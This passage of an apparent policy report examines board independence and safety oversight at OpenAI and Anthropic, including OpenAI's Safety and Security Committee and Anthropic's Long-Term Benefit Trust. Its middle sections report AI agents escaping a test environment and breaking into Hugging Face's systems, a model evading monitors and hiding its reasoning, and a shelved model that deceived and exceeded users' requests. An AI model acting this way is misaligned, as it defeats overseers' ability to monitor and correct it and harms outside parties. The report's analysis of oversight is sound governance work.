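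Overlap between the two boards can also change what directors think the Foundation is for. When a lawyer at Musk's trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he replied that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He accurately described where the researchers work, but left out that the Foundation is also responsible for overseeing the company's safety decisions. Not For Private Gain is right to find this omission worrying from the chairman of both boards.

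The Foundation would still have a financial interest in OpenAI's success if the two had separate boards. Its assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Almost all of that was shares in OpenAI Group or rights to more of them. Even directors who had no contact with OpenAI's investors would know that a fall in its share price meant less money for grants. A coalition called Eyes on OpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify its assets, which would address this problem more directly than changing the directors.

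Four of the nine dual directors would have to leave OpenAI Group's board for directors who serve only the Foundation to hold a majority on the Foundation's present board. The Foundation appoints both boards, so it could do this without new legislation or the stockholders' consent. OpenAI Group would need replacements, who would have to answer to the Foundation without having a seat on its board.

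### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI has a written conflict-of-interest policy. According to its 2024 tax form, directors and officers must file a disclosure every year and confirm that they comply with the policy, which the nonprofit's audit committee oversees. The tax form also states that OpenAI makes no documents "available to the public except as required by law". The policy is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell when Taylor must leave a discussion about Sierra's market, or whether D'Angelo must report a holding in a chipmaker before a safety review.

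OpenAI has also not published OpenAI Group's findings on which directors are independent, or the standard the board used. No one has publicly confirmed who sits on the three independent committees, or even that they exist. OpenAI has not confirmed that the annual training has taken place, although Not For Private Gain notes that nobody would expect it to announce that. OpenAI has said that the Foundation's board approved the 2025 restructuring unanimously, with advice from independent financial advisers, but it has not said whether Altman or anyone else abstained.

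California's officials may know much more than the public does. The memorandum requires senior people from OpenAI Group to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. These meetings could be a good way to check the board's findings, but neither side has published what is discussed in them.

If OpenAI sold shares to the public, federal securities rules would require it to name its independent directors and describe the relationships its board considered in deciding they were independent. The prospectus should therefore show whether the board considered its directors' ties to Sierra, Quora, Nubank and BNY and judged those ties harmless, or did not consider them.

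#### The first annual mission report

At least once a year, OpenAI Group must publish a report that demonstrates its progress toward the mission. The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due around late October 2026. It had not appeared when Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September, and there was still no public sign of it in early December. The memorandum does not give a calendar date, so OpenAI might argue, on a generous reading of "at least annually", that the report can follow the end of its first full year.

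The memorandum's reporting requirement is stricter than Delaware's usual rule, which requires a public benefit corporation to report only to its stockholders, and only every two years. But as Ebrahim (2026) points out, the corporation's board decides what its benefit report covers.

Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to use the report to name the independent directors and the members of the three committees, and to explain how the board judges independence. It has also asked for examples of decisions in which directors' duties to the two organisations conflicted, and for an explanation of what the directors did. The memorandum requires none of this, so OpenAI could publish a long report on its mission without mentioning its directors' interests.

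## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in practice

Directors' outside interests matter most when the board has to judge whether a model is safe enough to use. The Foundation leaves most of those judgments to its Safety and Security Committee. Sam Altman was one of the committee's first members, and it now reviews his decisions.

### From May 2024 to the restructuring

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024. Earlier that month Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, had announced their departures, and Leike had written that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Bret Taylor chaired the committee, and the other directors on it were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. The remaining five members were senior employees who worked under Altman, so six of the nine members worked for OpenAI.

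The committee began with a 90-day review of OpenAI's safeguards. Including employees made some sense for that purpose, because they knew the safeguards best. The membership made much less sense for reviewing releases, since Altman would have been checking decisions he had made as chief executive. He had almost no financial stake in OpenAI, but he might still have found it hard to admit that one of his own decisions was wrong.

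In September 2024 the board re-formed the committee without Altman, Taylor or the employees. Zico Kolter, who had become a director a month earlier, became chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency who had joined in June. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee remained part of the nonprofit, and the memorandum with the California Attorney General barred the committee's chair from sitting on OpenAI Group's board.

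### The committee's powers

The committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in both the development and the deployment of models. Oversight during development is important because a model can do damage while OpenAI is still testing it.

OpenAI Group must give the committee an "effective approval right" over its safety and security actions, through a contract with the Foundation. Separately, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. If the committee does nothing, a release that needs its approval has to wait, but a release it can only halt can go ahead.

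OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders don't know which decisions need approval. The memorandum requires the approval right to be consistent with the committee's practice before the restructuring. OpenAI described that practice in September 2024, when it said that management would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a launch. A major new model would therefore need approval, but an internal test might not. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

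Kolter observes OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings and must receive anything its board gets about AI safety and security. This is a generous right for someone who isn't on that board, but it depends on what management tells the board. If managers consider an incident too minor for OpenAI Group's directors, this provision doesn't require them to tell Kolter about it.

The memorandum protects the committee's authority better than its members' seats. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing that authority, but apparently not before replacing a member. Most of the directors who would vote on a replacement also sit on OpenAI Group's board. There is no sign that they have used this power to remove a cautious member.

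### Who decides on a release

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. The internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough, and the Safety and Security Committee can intervene.

Suppose the advisory group wants three more months of testing and Altman wants to release the model now. He can overrule the group, but the committee can reverse his decision. Under the mission-only clause, the committee may not count stockholders' lost profits against the delay. If Altman and the advisory group agree that the model is ready, the committee can still block the release. But its members would be rejecting the unanimous advice of the people who had tested the model, and they would need good evidence of their own to do that confidently.

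The advisory group works under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal policy on dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with a California law and a European code of practice. Not For Private Gain argues that this weaker framework casts doubt on OpenAI's commitment to the older one. The newer framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, and it leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for judging risks and safeguards. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the newer framework.

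A company might write a legally enforceable policy narrowly and still intend to keep its broader promises. But California could not use these penalties against OpenAI for breaking an internal-testing promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The committee's oversight therefore matters more for internal tests than for releases.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how much the committee may have to judge for itself. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework contained no safeguards for that level because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it. Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was improvising the safeguards.

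The committee could not simply check whether OpenAI had followed an existing standard, and the evidence was mixed enough that a careful person could have voted either way. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra was also better at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to.

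According to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report, the committee has the final say over new models, including Astra. This is consistent with Stokel-Walker's account if it means the committee can overrule Altman. But OpenAI's overview does not mention the committee, and OpenAI has not published a vote or the members' reasons. Law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it has to make so little public.

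### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers comes from Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information or data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. Kolter said OpenAI had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

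Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing the performance of a committee he chairs, at a trial about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Not For Private Gain found his testimony encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. OpenAI released more than a dozen models between September 2024 and May 2026, so formal requests seem to have been uncommon.

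The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays management didn't mind, such as an extra week to finish a test. We would learn more from a case in which Altman objected to an expensive delay and the committee insisted on it.

The requests for data may have done more good than the formal requests for delay. Asking for a missing test result also delays the release, but a member can do it without accusing anyone of recklessness. Managers who expect such requests also have a reason to finish the tests before they come to the committee.

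### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

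Management most likely made the decision to shelve the model. Jain, a manager, explained it as the company's own. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) also credits OpenAI as a company and calls its decision "seemingly unilateral". The committee may have advised management or approved the decision, but there is no public evidence that it ordered it.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson writes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Managers who own shares, or whose reputations depend on the company's success, were apparently still willing to accept these consequences. They may also have expected the committee to refuse the release, in which case its power to halt models affected their decision even though the committee did not use it. Either way, the case does not show what the committee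 would do if management wanted to release a model.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

The break-in happened during an internal test. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. A committee that looked only at proposed releases would have had no reason to review the unreleased model.

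Most of the dates below come from Not For Private Gain, which relied largely on OpenAI's own reports and an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Committee's known role |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart begin communicating | None |
| 27 June | OpenAI staff link suspicious activity to the test but advise that they need not stop it | None |
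| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server | None |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after a repair | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | Later oversees OpenAI's investigation |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in some model work | None |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | None |
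| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | Had the final say, according to CNMO科技 |

#### What the committee could have done beforehand

OpenAI has not disclosed whether or when the committee learned of any of the warning signs. If staff told the members about the suspicious activity on 27 June, they had ten days to object before the tests resumed, and they share responsibility for what followed. If nobody told them, OpenAI's procedure for reporting incidents to the committee was inadequate.

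Part-time members could have acted on a warning. Outside directors worked about five hours a week in 2024, which would have given members about seven hours over those ten days. That is enough time to hold a call, question the people running the test and order them to keep it switched off until they understood what had happened.

But part-time members could not have found the problem themselves. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute each, four members who each worked five hours a week would have needed more than a year to read them. OpenAI's full-time staff had noticed some of the communication in May but had not understood its significance.

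The committee could have asked simpler questions, such as whether OpenAI's monitors covered its internal tests. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A member could have discovered this by asking for a list of unmonitored tests, without reading any messages. The members may have asked and received a wrong answer, but there is no public evidence of that either.

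#### What it did afterwards

OpenAI said that the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, but it has said little about what this oversight involved. The company published a technical report in August and let METR and Redwood investigate. These were good steps, but nobody has explained whether the committee requested them, chose the outside investigators or read their findings before publication.

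OpenAI also changed its safety practices after finding that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. On 7 August it told Axios that it was expanding its testing and pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, Axios, 2026). On 18 August it announced a further pause in some model work (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Axios, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, a serious expense given how much the company spends on chips.

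These accounts attribute the changes to the company. The committee may have pressed for them in private, and if it did, the 20% overhead would be strong evidence of its influence. But according to CNMO科技, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by 10 September, and OpenAI had not answered questions about his position. A chair may get more from managers by keeping disagreements private, but then the public can't tell whether the committee is demanding or passive.

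OpenAI's decision to restart its largest training run on 28 August deserved as much scrutiny as a release, because the break-in had just shown that a model could harm outsiders before its release. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development, so the committee had good grounds to ask for a say in the restart. OpenAI has not said whether the committee reviewed the restart.

### The members' outside ties

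Kolter has had ties of his own to the AI industry. When he became a director in August 2024, OpenAI said he was chief expert at Bosch, the German engineering company, and chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, a start-up he had co-founded that tests AI models for security weaknesses. OpenAI tested its o3-mini model on Gray Swan's platform in early 2025. The value of his stake in Gray Swan does not seem to be public, nor do any payments OpenAI has made to the company.

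Kolter's tie to Gray Swan is more relevant to the committee than the research grant OpenAI's nonprofit made to Carnegie Mellon. Gray Swan gains when AI developers do more testing, which could make Kolter more cautious about releases. But Gray Swan also has a reason not to annoy OpenAI, a large potential customer. If the committee had to decide whether Gray Swan's tests of a model were good enough, Kolter should recuse himself.

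D'Angelo's interests in Poe and the chipmaker Cerebras are harder to reconcile with his seat on the committee. Seligman and Nakasone have no known business ties of this kind.

D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone also sit on OpenAI Group's board. This creates less of a legal conflict on safety questions than on most others, because the mission-only clause applies to them on both boards. The three directors may still come to see decisions as the company's managers do. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

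#### Paul Christiano

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots using people's ratings of their answers.

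Christiano is unusually blunt about the danger of AI for someone who is a director of an AI developer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He thinks that AI may soon automate AI research and speed up progress enormously, and that current training methods could teach AI agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

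Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it considerably "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he said joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices. He also wrote that the other committee members were taking the issues seriously. This is encouraging, but he wrote it on the day the Foundation announced his appointment, before he had much chance to see them handle a difficult decision.

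Christiano also remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced AI models, including OpenAI's. Without a recusal, he could help the government judge a model whose release he had approved as a director. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government role he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

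The recusal from OpenAI matters was probably unavoidable. US criminal law generally bars federal employees from working on specific matters that affect the finances of an organisation they serve as a director. The recusal from all model evaluations is broader and sensible, because a poor result for Anthropic or Google could help OpenAI. But it also hurts the public, since the government loses one of its most qualified experts for this work.

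The Foundation has not said whether Christiano's recusal covers work on general standards for AI developers, which would affect OpenAI without being specifically about it. His earlier government work may also have given him confidential details of rivals' models, which he must not share with OpenAI. OpenAI employees could hold stakes in the company when he worked there, but neither he nor the Foundation said in September whether he still has one.

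### Whether independence, expertise, staff or information is the tightest limit

Lack of expertise is probably the committee's least serious problem. Kolter and Christiano can judge technical evidence about a model, and Nakasone knows cybersecurity. The committee could use another member with experience investigating accidents, but its current members would probably have understood the warning signs if somebody had explained them.

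Independence is a more serious concern, mainly because of D'Angelo's business interests and the three members' seats on OpenAI Group's board. But even five members with no outside ties could not have stopped a test that nobody had told them was dangerous. In the Hugging Face incident, the committee's main constraint seems to have been a lack of information, a problem that a shortage of staff makes worse.

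The committee has to learn most of what it knows from the people it oversees. They may disagree about what is worth reporting, and the teams that assess risks can change. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A reorganisation would not necessarily make OpenAI less safe, but the committee would need to know who was now responsible for warning it.

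Employees must also be willing to speak up. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who then wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that their dismissals made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They deny leaking information to the press and say they worked with outside organisations in good faith. This is only their side of the dispute, and OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to dismiss them.

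But Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. The committee was supposed to oversee that investigation, so it had a strong reason to find out for itself why they had been dismissed, rather than rely on the explanation of the managers who dismissed them.

The letter also asked OpenAI not to go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor. The committee could impose such a limit under its own powers, at least for a particular model. Astra's safety overview had already reported a decline in monitorability, so the members could know about this problem without a leak.

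Outside assessors could give the committee another source of information. In September Altman promised independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. The assessors would be especially useful to the committee if they could report to it directly, without first agreeing with management on what to tell it.

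The committee also needs people who work for it every day. The Foundation has no known staff of this kind, although it has hired people to run its grant programmes, and it had no chief executive in early September, according to Not For Private Gain. It might have oversight staff it has not announced, but this seems unlikely because it has announced other hires.

The Foundation could afford to hire investigators. Twenty of them at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million, which is 2% of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year. It also has the right to borrow OpenAI Group's staff without charge.

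Borrowed employees would know OpenAI's systems well, but they would expect to return to jobs under the managers they had investigated. The Foundation would do better to hire at least some of its own investigators and give them direct access to OpenAI's incident reports. With that access, an investigator could have called Kolter on 27 June, ten days before OpenAI resumed the tests.

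## Anthropic's trustees without a financial stake

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), not a nonprofit. No charity controls it, so state attorneys general do not supervise it the way California's and Delaware's supervise the OpenAI Foundation. Comparing it with OpenAI is still useful because people who are not allowed to profit from Anthropic choose most of its directors. In 2019 OpenAI limited how many of its directors could hold a financial stake. Anthropic's restriction applies one level higher, to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors but does not manage the company.

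### What the trust is supposed to do

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it argued that corporate law makes directors answer mainly to stockholders, who elect them, can remove and sue them, and often pay them in shares. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining, but the general public has no contract with an AI company and cannot charge it for harm. PBC status lets directors consider that harm but gives them no particular incentive to do so. Anthropic therefore wanted a majority of its directors to be chosen by someone other than investors.

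Anthropic expected the trust to intervene only in rare decisions with very large consequences, such as how carefully to test a future model for catastrophic risks when a competitor might release its own first.

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement, explain that it is a purpose trust, which means its trustees pursue a stated purpose instead of looking after named beneficiaries. The trust's purpose matches the company's own, so the trustees must ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with responsible AI development and the interests of the people it affects.

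This mandate is weaker than the trustees' lack of a financial stake might suggest, because it includes considering stockholders' interests. In the earlier example of a three-month delay for safety testing, Anthropic's trustees could properly count the stockholders' lost sales against the delay. The mission-only clause forbids OpenAI Group's directors to do this.

### From one director to four

The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect directors but pays it nothing. At first the trust could elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, and Anthropic promised the trust a majority within four years. The company said the gradual start would let it correct mistakes in an untested structure.

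The board has since grown to seven seats. The trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus for Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing. One of the four seats needs an additional approval. Depending on its terms, this condition could matter a great deal, because the trust would not control a majority if it could fill only three seats by itself.

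The trust also has to use its rights. Jay Kreps, a software executive, left one of its board seats in May 2026 after two years, and the seat was still empty on 7 October. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) presumes in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that Kreps had a conflict of interest, but gives no evidence.

| Director on 7 October 2026 | Main role | Who elected the director |
|---|---|---|
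| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder | Common stockholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president and co-founder | Common stockholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capitalist | Preferred stockholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former White House official | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
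| Vacant | | The trust |

The trust had elected three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for at least four months, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board, but its directors could not outvote the other three.

### How trustees get their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the founders' involvement could help preserve the mission but could also raise questions about the trustees' independence. The founders knew better than anyone what they wanted the trust to protect, but they were also helping to choose the people who would later elect most of the board that oversees them.

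This influence should fade, because sitting trustees now choose new ones by majority vote. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, remains from the first five trustees. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees in late 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant.

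Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many. Morley and his colleagues say the short terms make trustees re-evaluate one another often. The short terms also mean that a trustee who regularly disagrees with the others can lose the seat within a year.

The company still has some influence over who becomes a trustee. The 2023 terms required trustees to consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees and to consider their views. Under the final prospectus, trustees must notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee before they appoint anyone. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* She therefore learns in advance who will join the body that elects most of the board overseeing her. She has no veto that we know of, but the trustees rely on her company for information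 and might hesitate to appoint someone she strongly opposed.

Anthropic created the trust partly to make its board more independent, but the trust also allows Daniela Amodei, a senior manager, to serve on the nominating committee. Nasdaq, which lists Anthropic's shares, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations. It exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

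### What "financially disinterested" rules out

When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it said that trustees hold no equity in the company, do not share in its profits and are paid only for their time and service. A trustee who votes for a cautious director therefore does not lose money if that director delays a model. These terms are stricter than OpenAI's 2019 rule.

The July description covers interests in Anthropic itself, but trustees can also have indirect interests. After the listing, Google owned 13.4% of the company and Amazon owned 14.6%, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at a total value of about $1.5 trillion. Anyone who owns Amazon shares therefore has a small interest in Anthropic. That interest is surely immaterial for a trustee whose pension fund holds a little Amazon stock. A trustee with several million dollars in Broadcom would have a more serious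 conflict, because Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to finance the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November.

A trustee can also have a financial interest in a future job at Anthropic. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026. In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). During his seven months as a trustee, the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board and appointed Bernanke.

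Nothing suggests that Cuéllar did anyone a favour as a trustee, and Anthropic had obvious reasons to want him. But a trustee who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to avoid upsetting its managers, and an executive's pay is likely to be far higher than a trustee's. It matters when he and Anthropic began to discuss the job, and whether he stepped aside from the trust's decisions during those talks. US officials negotiating for a job with a company must stop working on matters that affect its finances. A similar rule for trustees, or a year's wait before they could join Anthropic's staff, would address this conflict of interest with few drawbacks.

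### Departures and empty seats

Two of the first trustees left because of other roles. Jason Matheny, who runs RAND, a research organisation that advises governments, resigned in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, now an OpenAI Foundation director, left in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). Evaluating Anthropic's models for the government would have conflicted with helping to choose the company's directors.

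Both men did what a conflict rule should require, but the trust lost a lot of knowledge about AI when they left. Christiano was its only alignment researcher. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the first public version of the prospectus, still describes the trustees as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". In late 2026, AI safety was the least evident of these. Stubbs uses AI in his research and has written about making AI-assisted science reproducible. That experience is useful, but it is not the same as studying how an AI system might escape human control. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

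This criticism is fair, though perhaps less damaging than it would be for OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has to judge models. Anthropic's trustees mostly have to judge people, and someone who has run a central bank may be good at telling whether a director will stand up to a chief executive. But the trustees also advise Anthropic on AI risks, and for that they could use at least one member who can challenge the company's researchers on technical grounds.

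The trust has also been short of members. It had only three trustees just before Bernanke joined in July 2026, and again between Cuéllar's departure in August and Stubbs's appointment in October. If a majority of sitting trustees was enough to act, two people could have decided during those periods who held four of the seven board seats at a company worth nearly $1 trillion. The trustees may have been careful about whom they appointed, but each trustee's conflicts matter more when there are so few.

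### The founders' votes

The listing on 19 November 2026 left the trust with four seats and gave Anthropic's seven co-founders control of most other stockholder votes. They hold that control through a single Class F share, which belongs to a company they own together. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of the terms in the table.

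| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, co-founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F | The co-founders' company | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
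| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |

Stockholders elect the other three directors in a general vote, and the founders have enough votes to choose all three without any other stockholder's support. According to the prospectus, public stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

The founders hold about 57% of the general vote, somewhat more than 50.1%, because they also own Class A shares. Each owns about 240 million, and together these make up about a tenth of the company. Amazon, Google and the Public Benefit Fund own about a third of the company in non-voting shares, so the founders have around 15% of the Class A votes. Dario Amodei can also vote shares that belong to two charities, under agreements the charities cannot revoke, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).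 Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of his or her Anthropic equity, but those two agreements show that a founder can keep voting shares after giving them away.

Anthropic says it adopted the arrangement because its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported before the listing that the extra votes were meant to shield them from pressure by outside stockholders. This could well help safety, because a founder who wants to delay a model need not fear that investors will replace the three directors the trust does not choose. But it could equally protect a founder who wants to release a model too early.

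If most of the co-founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once fewer than three co-founders have been left at their company for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so an outside investor could not replace most directors in one year. The share held by Anthropic's trust has no expiry date, so it could outlast the founders' control.

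### Who could stop a risky release

Suppose Anthropic's safety staff find that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Dario Amodei thinks the safeguards are good enough and wants to release it next week, but the staff disagree.

Management would decide first. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer made such decisions and informed the board and the trust before going ahead. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no "explicit mandate" in the prospectus to leave these decisions to the board. So the staff would have to persuade Amodei or get a director's attention.

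If staff and managers disagreed about a model, Narasimhan and Liddell would be the obvious directors to approach, because they make up the board's safety and risk committee. The trust elected both. Narasimhan has overseen the development of more than 35 medicines and knows how a regulated industry decides whether a product is safe. But neither director is an AI specialist, and as part-time directors they would depend on those same staff and managers.

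The full board could stop the release by majority vote. If the three other directors supported Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. If one of the four found the safeguards adequate, the release would go ahead by four votes to three. If one of the four seats were empty, the trust's remaining directors could at best force a tie, and the release would still go ahead because managers can make it on their own authority.

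The trustees have no vote on the release. They could ask for the test results, because the 2023 terms give them a broad right to information. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trust must also receive advance notice of certain major actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or most of the company's shares, but selling customers access to a model does not seem to be one of them.

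The trustees' strongest power is to remove and replace directors, but removal alone would not be enough to block the release. If two of the trust's four directors favoured the release, the board would support it by five to two. Removing both would still leave a majority of three to two in favour. To block the release, the trustees would have to find two replacements who opposed it and seat them within a week, although they had left Kreps's seat empty for at least four months.

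A threat to remove directors could work faster, but it would be less effective against someone like Hastings, a billionaire who hardly needs the position. The trustees could also argue with Amodei, who might prefer a short delay to a public dispute with the people who elect most of his board.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. It can do so if its four directors act together, but the trustees themselves have no general veto, because the prospectus gives their share no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

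Stockholders could also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit. The listing lowered the stake they need from 2% of the stock, about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, to $2 million, or about 22,500 shares at the price on 20 November. A safety campaign group could afford that, but it would probably lose if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest. A court would also be unlikely to reach a judgment within a week.

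Anthropic's business partners might press it to avoid a delay even though their shares carry no votes. According to Rijo, Google can make some of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, so a long delay could lose the company funding as well as sales. Anthropic also had about $70.7 billion in contractual commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, mostly for computing. As Zinner points out, such contracts do not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. The $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from the listing also makes a delay easier to afford.

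The trust's best-documented acts are appointments, and its effect on safety decisions is much harder to see. It advises Anthropic's leaders privately, so if a trustee persuaded Amodei to test a model for another month, outsiders would see no vote or dismissed director. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trustees. It would help if they used this annual commentary to describe disagreements with management and what happened next.

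### If the trust's directors own shares

The ban on financial interests applies to the trustees but not to the directors they elect. Anthropic observed in 2023 that paying directors in stock aligns them with stockholders. The trustees choose directors but do not vote on releases themselves. If the directors they elect own Anthropic shares, those directors have a financial stake in the releases they vote on.

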